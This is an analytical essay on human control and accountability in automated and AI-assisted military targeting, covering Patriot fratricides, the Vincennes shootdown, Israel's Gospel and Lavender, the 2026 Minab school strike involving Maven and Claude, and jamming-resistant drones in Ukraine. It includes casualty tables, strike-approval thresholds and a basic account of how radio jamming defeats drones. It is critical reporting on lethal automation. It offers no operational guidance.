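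Riggs also reports that another battery, about 100 miles to the south, was ordered to launch at the other F/A-18 in White's pair. The screen had started showing that aircraft as a missile too. The officers held their fire and examined its flight data, using a tab on the display that showed whether a target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. They were further to the rear and had more time. If Riggs's sources are right, this is the best evidence from 2003 that a person in the chain can stop such a mistake, but the officers needed both a few spare moments and a willingness to doubt the screen.

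### The Vincennes: correct data, mistaken people

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and displays. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The recorded data showed an airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned corridor and transmitting a civilian code.

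The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats and believed an F-14 fighter was diving towards them. One operator had picked up a momentary military code and attributed it to the airliner. He had left his identification equipment trained on the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Another crew member then repeatedly reported that the contact was descending, although his own console must have shown it climbing. Fogarty's medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a stressed person unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit what he expects.

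The ship's air-warfare officer passed the false reports to Captain Will Rogers without checking the console in front of him. Rogers had asked the regional naval commander to approve an attack if the aircraft did not turn away. The commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. The commander had no live data link to the ship and could not check the identification himself. The chain of command was formally intact, since Rogers received reports from his crew, got permission from his superior and made the decision to fire. He even held off when the aircraft reached twenty miles, the distance at which he had said he would attack, and decided to fire about seven minutes after the ship first detected it.

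Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system. The two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last false report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it decided the outcome, given the gunfight, the unanswered warnings and the shortage of time. The equipment was also partly at fault, because the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude and an operator had to move the identification equipment's search area by hand to follow an aircraft.

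Telling crews to trust the machine less might have saved three lives in 2003, when two Patriot crews believed an incorrect display. It would have been poor advice in 1988 for the officers of the Vincennes, who neglected a correct one. In all three cases, it might have helped if somebody not already committed to an answer had checked a basic measurement, such as height or speed.

### Who was held responsible

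No inquiry led to a lasting penalty for anyone. After the Vincennes shootdown, Crist sent the air-warfare officer a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to check his information. Crowe opposed the letter, and the defense secretary had it withdrawn. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the United States apologised and offered the families compensation.

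American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and that nobody faced charges or discipline. In White's case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he did not abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight. Central Command eventually decided not to discipline anyone, although NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the command's investigators had found violations of standard launch procedures.

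Investigators could identify who had fired, and it seems right not to punish crews for doing what the Army had taught them. But Hawley traces the failures to decisions that software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and none of the published findings holds any of these people personally responsible.

Problems with data made the inquiries harder. None of the data recorders in the battalion involved in White's death was working, according to Riggs. The Tornado inquiry took a year, partly because Britain had trouble getting American technical data in a usable format, according to the British parliament's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*. A government that loses people to an ally's weapon may therefore struggle to establish what happened even when the ally cooperates.

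### What changed afterwards

Fogarty recommended that the Navy redesign the Aegis displays so that the large screens could show altitude, and that it practise distinguishing airliners from attacking aircraft. After the Tornado was shot down, the RAF's reviewing commander asked for an IFF check on every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

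The Air Force made the most drastic change. After White's death, it withdrew the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved. This added another person to the decision to fire after a target had been labelled, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the effect of the delay was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

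The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control, better identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army added oversight of firing decisions and began teaching crews to question the software's classifications, but it did not lengthen their training much. Official policy already required "positive human control", which Hawley says could mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls. In a 2006 test of software designed partly to correct the failures of 2003, crews still made similar mistakes far too often. Hawley reported in 2017 that crews were still making such errors in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

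## Israel's target-generating systems in Gaza

Israeli officers choosing targets in Gaza from October 2023 could often have taken longer than the Patriot crews, who had a minute at most because they believed a missile was coming at them. Many of the officers' targets were low-ranking fighters at home who posed no immediate threat. The officers hurried because their superiors wanted a large number of targets quickly. Software helped them find those targets, and new orders let more junior officers approve the strikes.

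The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, led an attack that killed around 1,200 people in Israel. Gaza's health authorities count more than 73,000 Palestinians killed since then, according to *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026).

### What Gospel and Lavender do

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, deals mainly with places. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) first used it operationally in 2021. It combines data from separate datasets and suggests buildings and other objects for an analyst to research, according to an account by the IDF (2024), updated in October 2026. The data include phone conversations, satellite images and mobile phone signals, as Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, reported for the New York Times. (American forces use a comparable system,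 Maven.)

Lavender is one of the databases that list the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants, according to sixteen soldiers and officials who spoke to the Times. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes it as assigning suspicion ratings to people. But the IDF told the Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the military has no AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. Outsiders cannot inspect Lavender to settle the dispute. For the chain of command, what an officer had to do after finding a name in the database matters more.

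Kingsley describes one common method, in which software compared a phone's location with its owner's home address and, if the two roughly matched, flagged and recorded the owner's calls. Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to the calls to decide whether they had found a wanted militant. If they had, officers estimated how many civilians a strike might kill and began to plan it. According to The Conversation, another tool, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the military when a person marked by Lavender came home, often to a family.

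### The reported figures

The best-known figures come from Abraham (2024), *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its partner Local Call. Six unnamed intelligence sources told Abraham that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the same reporting gives an error rate of about 10 per cent, which the army allegedly found tolerable. RUSI saw no sign that anyone corrected the model while it was in use.

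If the 10 per cent error rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, Lavender marked about 3,700 of them wrongly. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Checking that a target is male would catch a woman whom the software had mistaken for a militant, but not a man using his militant brother's phone. The 20-second figure is one person's account of their own habit, and the 10 per cent depends on who did the checking and what they counted as an error.

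Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army had once created about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-based targeting division, which used Gospel, generated 100 a day during the 2021 fighting. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes him alongside seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. One of the seven, who had worked in the targeting division, said the division judged its staff by how many targets they generated.

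### Lower approval for more deaths

At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five civilian deaths, and rarely ten or more. Under the new order, they needed a senior commander's approval only if the target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school. Kingsley and his colleagues based this account on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials.

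The order changed how Israel attacked even people it had known about for years. In 2014 the air force attacked the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, a militia allied with Hamas. It first telephoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everybody got out alive. On 10 October 2023 it dropped a one-ton bomb without warning on a house he was visiting. His brother says the bomb killed al-Najjar and 20 members of his extended family. Officers hardly needed AI to identify al-Najjar, so the looser rules probably explain most of the difference between the two attacks.

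Strikes on thousands of junior fighters depended on both the software and the order. Officers had previously relied on a "target bank" of people and places that analysts had already vetted, but the air force used up much of it within days. They would soon have run short of targets without automated tools, and many of the homes that the tools proposed would have needed higher approval or been rejected without the order's new permission. A security official told +972 Magazine that, in his time, a strike on a home that was expected to kill five civilians was approved only if a senior Hamas commander lived there.

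Late on 8 October, the high command capped the number of civilians that all strikes together could endanger at 500 a day. It removed the cap two days later, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they believed were lawful. By the army's count, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or nearly 430 a day. At that pace, the cap would have allowed an average of just over one endangered civilian per target. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, saw a different danger, that officers might read the cap as a quota.

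Software and strikes on junior fighters explain only part of the campaign. In the first five days, the army classed half of its targets as "power targets", a category that includes residential towers and public buildings. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the army attacked such buildings mainly to put pressure on Palestinian society. The military said they all had a legitimate military purpose.

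### Decisions that stayed at the top

Political and military leaders still made the decisions that shaped the campaign. They set out to destroy Hamas completely, and the military leadership widened the list of permissible targets, set the casualty limit and made roof warnings optional. From November 2023, the military halved the limit for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat, which shows that orders from the top were still reaching the officers below.

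Four officers told the Times that senior generals, and sometimes political leaders, had to approve strikes on Hamas leaders that endangered more than 100 civilians. Three of them said that Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, was one of those targets. The monitoring group Airwars estimated that the attack on Biari killed at least 125 other people. In its reply to the Times, the IDF (2025) denied that it had ever approved a strike expected to endanger more than 100 people to kill a single commander. It said it had attacked senior figures while they were operating with other militants from essential military infrastructure. The officers and the IDF may be describing some of the same strikes but disagreeing about what the target was.

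For an ordinary strike on a junior fighter, the leaders' role was mostly to set a limit on civilian deaths in advance. NATO's leaders also authorise a level of collateral damage in advance, and the IDF says that its thresholds are standard practice. It says that the thresholds determine which level of command may decide on a strike, and that the commander must still judge whether each strike is proportionate. On that account, an officer with a limit of 20 would still have to refuse a strike expected to kill 15 civilians if the target were a lookout.

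One of +972 Magazine's sources said that when the general directive becomes "Collateral Damage 5", "we can act on all target files that are five or less". The limit then serves as permission to strike, and an officer only has to compare it with the collateral damage estimate in the file, a step that could be automated.

A general limit on civilian deaths isn't enough to control individual strikes, because it doesn't account for the purpose of each one. The law requires a commander to weigh the expected harm to, say, twenty civilians against the military gain, which is very different when the target is a crew about to launch rockets than when it is a money changer. The leaders who set the limit are responsible for the policy, but the officer who approves a strike has to control it, and needs a decent estimate of who is in the building to do so.

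Officers often had a poor estimate of how many people were in a building. According to 17 soldiers and officials, intelligence officers routinely used a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels. They assumed that a building's residents had left at the same rate as everyone else in the area. If 50 people had lived in a building and phone use nearby had fallen by 70 per cent, the model would estimate that 15 people remained, which was under the limit, even if three displaced families had just moved in. The model also counted people as absent if their phones had no power.

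The estimates also went out of date quickly. In November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked his location. He had left, and the strike killed two women. Senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model's estimates were badly wrong.

Reports from subordinates should have exposed such errors, but eleven officers involved in target selection told the Times that the military rarely tried to count the civilian dead in after-action reviews. Without those counts, a general who allowed 20 expected deaths could not have known whether the strikes were killing 20 people or 60. The military says that it does assess the aftermath of its strikes and that these assessments have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. It also says it had carried out tens of thousands of targeting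 missions by early 2025.

### The military's account of its checks

According to the IDF, a software suggestion must pass through several people before it can lead to a strike. A trained analyst independently examines the sources behind the suggestion and decides whether the object or person is a lawful target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve that finding. Specialists then give operational and legal advice, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. An analyst may not identify someone as a target merely because the name is in Lavender.

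At least eight officers told the Times that the amount of checking varied by unit. Some units confirmed that someone was a militant only after hearing the person talk about belonging to Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF replied that it knew of no such cases, that they would breach its rules, and that a commander might have stopped the strikes later. It also noted that the three officers were among more than a hundred interviewees. That is a fair caution, but the more relevant comparison is with the more than 25 interviewees who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets.

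A commander's later check is also limited. The commander can question the choice of bomb or the number of neighbours at risk, but may be unable to tell from the target file whether the analyst spent an hour or 20 seconds checking the name. Several people can therefore approve a target while all relying on the same unchecked label, much as the Patriot batteries confirmed one another's false missile detection.

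In Ynet's *IDF: Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected*, Israeli defence officials say that officers reviewing targets rejected hundreds because of the risk to civilians or hostages, and that any officer in the process can halt a strike. It is hard to judge how demanding the review was without knowing how many targets they approved.

The military has also changed its emphasis. In November 2023 its spokesperson said that Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". A month later, OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military as saying that AI was helping it select many of its targets in real time. The military now insists that its tools do not select or generate targets on their own. These statements are consistent if an analyst always made the final decision. But the military once presented the speed of its software as an achievement,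 and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observed that the military did not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

### What outsiders can verify

The evidence for the order of 7 October is stronger than the evidence for the claims about Lavender. Times reporters checked the text of the military orders with officers who knew them, and the military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed, though it denies giving officers sweeping authority to endanger 20 civilians. Airwars also documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people in October 2023, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere. This count supports the claim that Israel had relaxed its limits, but it does not show how officers chose the targets.

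In 2025, journalists obtained figures from a classified Israeli intelligence database listing 47,653 people the army considered active in the military wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. As of May that year, the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of them. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* derives its percentage by comparing that number with the total death toll. The percentage would be lower if the army had killed many fighters it never identified. It also does not measure Lavender's accuracy, because a child killed beside a correctly identified fighter and a man the software wrongly marked both count as civilian deaths.

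The newest testimony comes from *NAZA*, a documentary that Abraham made with Rachel Szor and named after the Hebrew military term for collateral damage. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the directors say they interviewed 24 soldiers anonymously, most of them intelligence officers. One said that in hundreds of cases he heard families going about their lives before he gave clearance to bomb them. According to Balmer, other officers told the filmmakers that the words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, were enough to trigger a strike. The directors had already published some of the testimony in earlier articles, so the film does not confirm those articles wholly independently.

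*Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the military responded on 1 October 2026. It denied ever planning a strike expected to kill anywhere near 500 civilians, the figure Abraham had given. It also said that no binding order had ever given officers automatic permission to endanger a set number of people, whether 20 when targeting a junior fighter or 200 when targeting a senior commander. The second denial is about written rules, while the soldiers were mostly describing practice.

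The military also objected that the interviewees usually knew only the early intelligence stages, not how commanders planned and approved strikes. That may well be true of many of them, but the same separation may have left commanders knowing just as little about how the targets were identified. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, which is critical of the film, says that the real dispute is over the limits on civilian harm and the reliability of the estimates. To resolve it, an investigator would need records of individual strikes showing who approved each one, what that person had checked, and the predicted number of deaths.

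## The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. An American general has since investigated the strike. The general's report should record who approved the target and what that person had checked, information that outsiders lack for Gaza. The Pentagon had not published the report by late October. Almost everything known about the decisions inside the chain of command comes from unnamed officials, some of whom spoke to Bloomberg for a reconstruction published in September.

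### What hit the school

The school building had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) puts the school less than 100 yards from the base and cites satellite images showing that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had a website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times. The introduction to Boothby's *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) raises the question of why Iran would place a school beside a military facility. Iran should answer that question, but an attacker must still find out what a building is before bombing it.

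The bombing of Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time. The provincial governor said the school was struck an hour later, according to Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school*. But Airwars (2026) quotes a teacher who remembered the first explosion at about 11.16, and cites a news site's time of 11.20. The school was already sending children home because of the war. Many bereaved parents said they had half an hour's notice or less, and teachers had stayed with the children who were still waiting.

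Witnesses also disagree about the number of missiles and the time between them. The injured teacher recalled less than a minute between two explosions. A Red Crescent doctor said that the principal moved pupils into the prayer room and phoned their parents after the first explosion, and that the second missile then hit that area. Iran's education ministry counted three strikes, as does Orenstein (2026) in *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis on the website Just Security. If less than a minute passed, nobody could realistically have studied the first hit before the second missile landed. If the principal had time to make calls, investigators should ask whether anyone was watching and could have called off the next missile.

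There is strong evidence that the United States carried out the strike. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and Orenstein notes that Iran has no Tomahawks. Two American officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) that a preliminary military inquiry had reached the same conclusion.

The missiles also seem to have hit what they were aimed at. Amnesty International (2026) found direct hits on the school and on 12 structures in the neighbouring compound. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), a UN fact-finding mission rejected the possibility that the school was hit by accident during an attack on the base. Somebody had therefore probably put the building on a target list, though they may not have known it was a school.

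### How many people died

Early death tolls were mostly higher than later ones. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and many foreign organisations repeated the figure. In April the local prosecutor lowered it to 156 after a detailed investigation. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said doctors could not at first identify about 40 per cent of the bodies, which may explain the overcount.

News reports differ slightly on how many deaths the UN mission found. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports at least 156, while *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports 157.

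| Deaths | Who reports the figure | Whom it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | Iran's education ministry, 1 March | Students only |
| 156 | Minab prosecutor, 9 April | 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus |
| At least 156 | UN mission, according to Yeung | 120 children and 26 teachers among them |
| 157 | UN mission, according to EconoTimes | 123 children among them |
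| At least 157 | Airwars, October | All identified by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under |
| 168 | Iranian state media; Amnesty International, March | Over 100 children among them |
| At least 175 | The Intercept, March | Mostly children |

The Airwars count is probably the most reliable minimum, because its researchers looked for independent sources for each name on the prosecutor's list and added others.

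### What Maven does

American military staffs chose many of their targets in Iran with the help of the Maven Smart System, decision-support software from the data company Palantir. Maven brings surveillance and other intelligence together in one program. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an officer can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping, and can finish in minutes what used to take hours or days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven also includes Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which is in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the model's use.

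Several groups of people choose and check a target before anyone fires at it. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps records of what each site is. Targeting officers at Central Command nominate sites from those records. American doctrine requires them to check each site's current use against all available intelligence rather than rely on its existing label. Military lawyers at each level confirm that the target is lawful, and civilian-harm specialists can assess who might be nearby. A commander then approves the target, and a crew launches the weapon.

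### How the error got through

American databases still wrongly listed the Minab site as an IRGC facility, according to a Bloomberg account summarised in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). For years, satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. Some analysts noticed, but nobody corrected the main database used for targeting. One of them flagged the changes in 2019 in a digital tool not linked to that database, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst had reported the change, as a subordinate should, but the report did not reach the people who needed it.

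According to The New York Times (2026), the DIA had also been concentrating on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, and Iran's navy was not a high priority. President Trump then made the navy a main target of the war. If that account is right, Central Command suddenly depended on records that the DIA had had little reason to keep up to date.

The nomination stage offered a chance to catch the mistake. According to three CNN sources, the platform that officers used to develop targets repeatedly displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and senior officials bypassed them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the sources believed this contributed directly to the strike. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven's recommendations for the first day included the site, and that some Central Command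 staff trusted those recommendations too much. In March, officials gave The Washington Post (2026) conflicting explanations. One was that the building was on an approved list as a factory, and another was that somebody had confused it with an arms depot.

A lawyer who reviewed the file would have read the same outdated label. Orenstein concludes that such a review would not have exposed the error, and therefore attributes the failure more to the system than to one person. Civilian-harm specialists might have re-examined the site, but they did not assess it before the strike. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role, according to EconoTimes. Analysts can also compare new satellite images with old ones, but Semafor could not establish whether anyone had asked for that. Without such a comparison, it notes, a reviewer with old information had little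 reason to doubt that the site was a military target.

Nobody has said publicly who approved the target. That person may have seen a nomination, a legal opinion and a software recommendation that all agreed, and taken their agreement as strong evidence that the target was valid. But if all three came from one DIA record, they were only as reliable as that record. There was also no aircrew to take a last look at the target, because a Tomahawk is unmanned, and the sailors who launch one cannot see the building it will hit.

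### How long proper checking would take

No published account gives the time reviewers spent on each of the roughly 1,000 targets from the first 24 hours, so the following figures are illustrative. They assume that all the checking had to happen within that day.

| Time per target | Total work | Reviewers working without pause | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 7 | 21 |
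| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 42 | 125 |

If an intelligence analyst, a lawyer and a civilian-harm specialist each spent an hour on every target, the command would need 375 people on eight-hour shifts. A staff that produces targets faster without adding reviewers will have less time to check each one.

But planners had begun on the target set months or years earlier, so most of this work could have been done before the day of the attack. Spread over three months, 1,000 hours of checking comes to about 11 hours a day, or roughly two people's work. The school had also been there for about a decade. Lack of time is therefore a weak excuse, though it would be a better one if the school was added late. Planners reportedly added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which repeats that report from The Washington Post, says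 it is unclear whether the school was among them.

More time would also have helped little if reviewers had spent it rereading the DIA's label. They would probably have learned more from ten minutes with a recent satellite image or the school's website than from an hour with the target file.

### The software's part in the decision

Accounts of what the software did are hard to compare because they use different verbs. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven recommended the site. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select or remove targets independently. All four statements could be true if the software ranked sites already in the databases and officers accepted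 most of the ranking.

In that case, people made the original mistake, as Semafor's sources say. The United States made a comparable error in 1999, long before Maven existed, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. Orenstein thinks that AI may nonetheless have made the old label more dangerous by passing it into the strike plan with "a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer who opens a ten-year-old record can see how old it is, but may mistake the same record for a new finding when it appears at the top of a list from an expensive new system.

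Software may also have done harm by making the target list longer. Staff who prepare every target by hand tend to start with the most important ones and have to look closely at each. If software lets them prepare a list in minutes, they can reach minor buildings on the first day, including ones that nobody has looked at for years. This explanation is plausible, but an investigator would need Maven's logs to test it. The logs might show how highly Maven ranked the school, what the officer saw on the screen, and how long the file was open.

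*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence for the claim by Maven's supporters that it makes targeting more accurate and reduces harm. The rise in deaths does not by itself show that the software caused it, since a military that attacks more places and employs fewer civilian-harm specialists would probably kill more civilians even without the software.

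David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting but a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. He is probably right, since no published account describes the software ordering or carrying out the attack. But a person would still have made the final decision even if they had approved a target list relying on a wrong label.

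Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September also warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI helps to make, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Whoever approved the strike on the school presumably had the authority to refuse, and there was time to do so because the building was stationary. But that officer seems to have had no reason to refuse, because the 2019 note was in another system and the warnings had been bypassed, and requiring one more signature would not have changed that.

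### Whether the strike was a crime

The UN mission reported on 17 September that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached this conclusion without American answers to its questions, according to a passage quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026). According to Rona's summary in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), the mission reasoned that the United States had recklessly failed to verify the target.

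Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The Opinio Juris article rejects the war-crimes analysis, although its author has no doubt that the United States, Israel and Iran all committed war crimes during the conflict.

Intent is a central difficulty. Orenstein argued in March that an attack on a school on its face violates the law of armed conflict, and that failing to take reasonable steps to check the building would be a separate violation. But he thought a war crime required intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence would not qualify. He also doubted that command responsibility would apply unless someone had specifically warned the commanders about the mistake.

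Reports since March make the failure look worse but do not quite establish that intent. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but nothing published suggests that the person who approved the strike saw the note. The officials who reportedly bypassed the warnings knew that some of their intelligence was old but did not know that one of the buildings was full of children.

Orenstein thinks dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, is a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to show that someone had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and negligently failed to carry it out. An officer who dismissed a warning to re-verify a target might well fit that description. But the offence covers only uniformed service members, so it would not apply to a civilian analyst, a contractor or a political appointee who cut the civilian-harm team.

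### More AI to check the AI

Central Command has responded partly by expanding Maven's role. Together with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, it has made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command has also added more publicly available information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

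The public information is probably the most useful addition because it does not come from the DIA's database. By checking a school's website, an analyst can find information that contradicts a military record, which rereading the record would not reveal.

The new flags are less reassuring because, if CNN's sources are right, officers already had warnings in February and bypassed them. A stricter system would block a target until a named officer had resolved the warning and recorded how, but it is unclear from the published descriptions whether Central Command requires this. Officers may also check targets less carefully when no flag appears. If 50 of 1,000 records are out of date and the software catches 45 of them, the other five will reach the commander appearing to have passed a check.

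Maven also still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. There are good reasons to keep software from rewriting official records, but a person must therefore transfer each correction from one system to the other, and this step failed after 2019.

### Who has answered for the strike

The published accounts do not name the targeting officers, the lawyers or the commander who approved the target, and they do not report that any of them was punished. The 2019 analyst, the only person known to have flagged the change, is also anonymous.

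The investigating general came from outside Central Command, which should make the inquiry more independent. But according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. That gives the command under investigation some control over when others can read about its conduct. Its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In 2017, an earlier head of the command testified that he was responsible for the raid in Yemen.

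Congress has received few answers about the strike. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and 46 Senate Democrats sent a similar request. AP (2026) found in July that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately. On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, for a release date by the 26th. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections. By comparison, the Pentagon published its inquiry into the Vincennes shootdown within the year.

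Hegseth's responsibility goes beyond publishing the report, because the Pentagon he runs had cut the staff who might have examined the site. When reporters asked about the school on 7 March, he said it was under investigation. President Trump, standing next to him, said without offering evidence that the strike was "done by Iran". According to an AP story in the Daily Herald, Trump later said he was not certain who was to blame, and then that he would accept the results of the Pentagon's investigation.

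## Jammed drones and digital command in the Russia–Ukraine war

A drone pilot in Ukraine can usually watch the target on a screen until the last moment, whereas the sailors who fire a Tomahawk cannot see the building it will hit. The drone pilot is therefore the last person in the chain of command who can notice a mistake. Jammers often cut the pilot's link to the drone in the final seconds, and both armies have responded with software that finishes the attack without the pilot. Who controls the drones matters because they cause an estimated 75 to 85 per cent of casualties in the front-line kill zone, according to *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, 2026).

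Both armies have also been building command software that shows lieutenants and generals the same live map. The map makes it easier for senior officers to interfere in a single attack, and small units have less reason to wait for their orders.

### How jamming cuts off the pilot

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, usually carrying explosives, that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. The video and the steering commands travel by radio, and a jammer drowns them out with noise on the same frequencies.

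A jammer doesn't need to be powerful, because radio signals weaken roughly with the square of the distance. If the pilot is ten kilometres from the drone and an equally strong jammer is on a truck 100 metres from it, the jammer's noise reaches the drone about 10,000 times more strongly than the pilot's commands. The drone is therefore most likely to lose contact with its pilot as it closes in on the truck.

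Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, served with a Ukrainian FPV drone team from late 2024 to early 2025 and left somewhat disillusioned because the drones were so easy to jam. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) thinks that Jajcay was right at the time, but that software for the drones' final approach has since largely solved the problem.

Another solution is to connect the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot affect. The pilot keeps control until impact, so a cable protects the chain of command better than any software does. But the drone has to carry and unwind the cable, which limits its range, and the cable can snag. Software could also save labour, which matters because Ukraine is short of soldiers. A soldier told Euromaidan Press, in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that one operator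 could attack several targets at once.

### One flight

*Ukranian Drones* follows a Ukrainian pilot, Lipa, and his navigator, Bober, on an attack near the Russian border. A surveillance drone had spotted signs of an enemy drone team in abandoned warehouses, and another pilot had twice tried to hit the site with ordinary drones. Lipa flew a small quadcopter that could chase and strike a target by itself once it had locked on.

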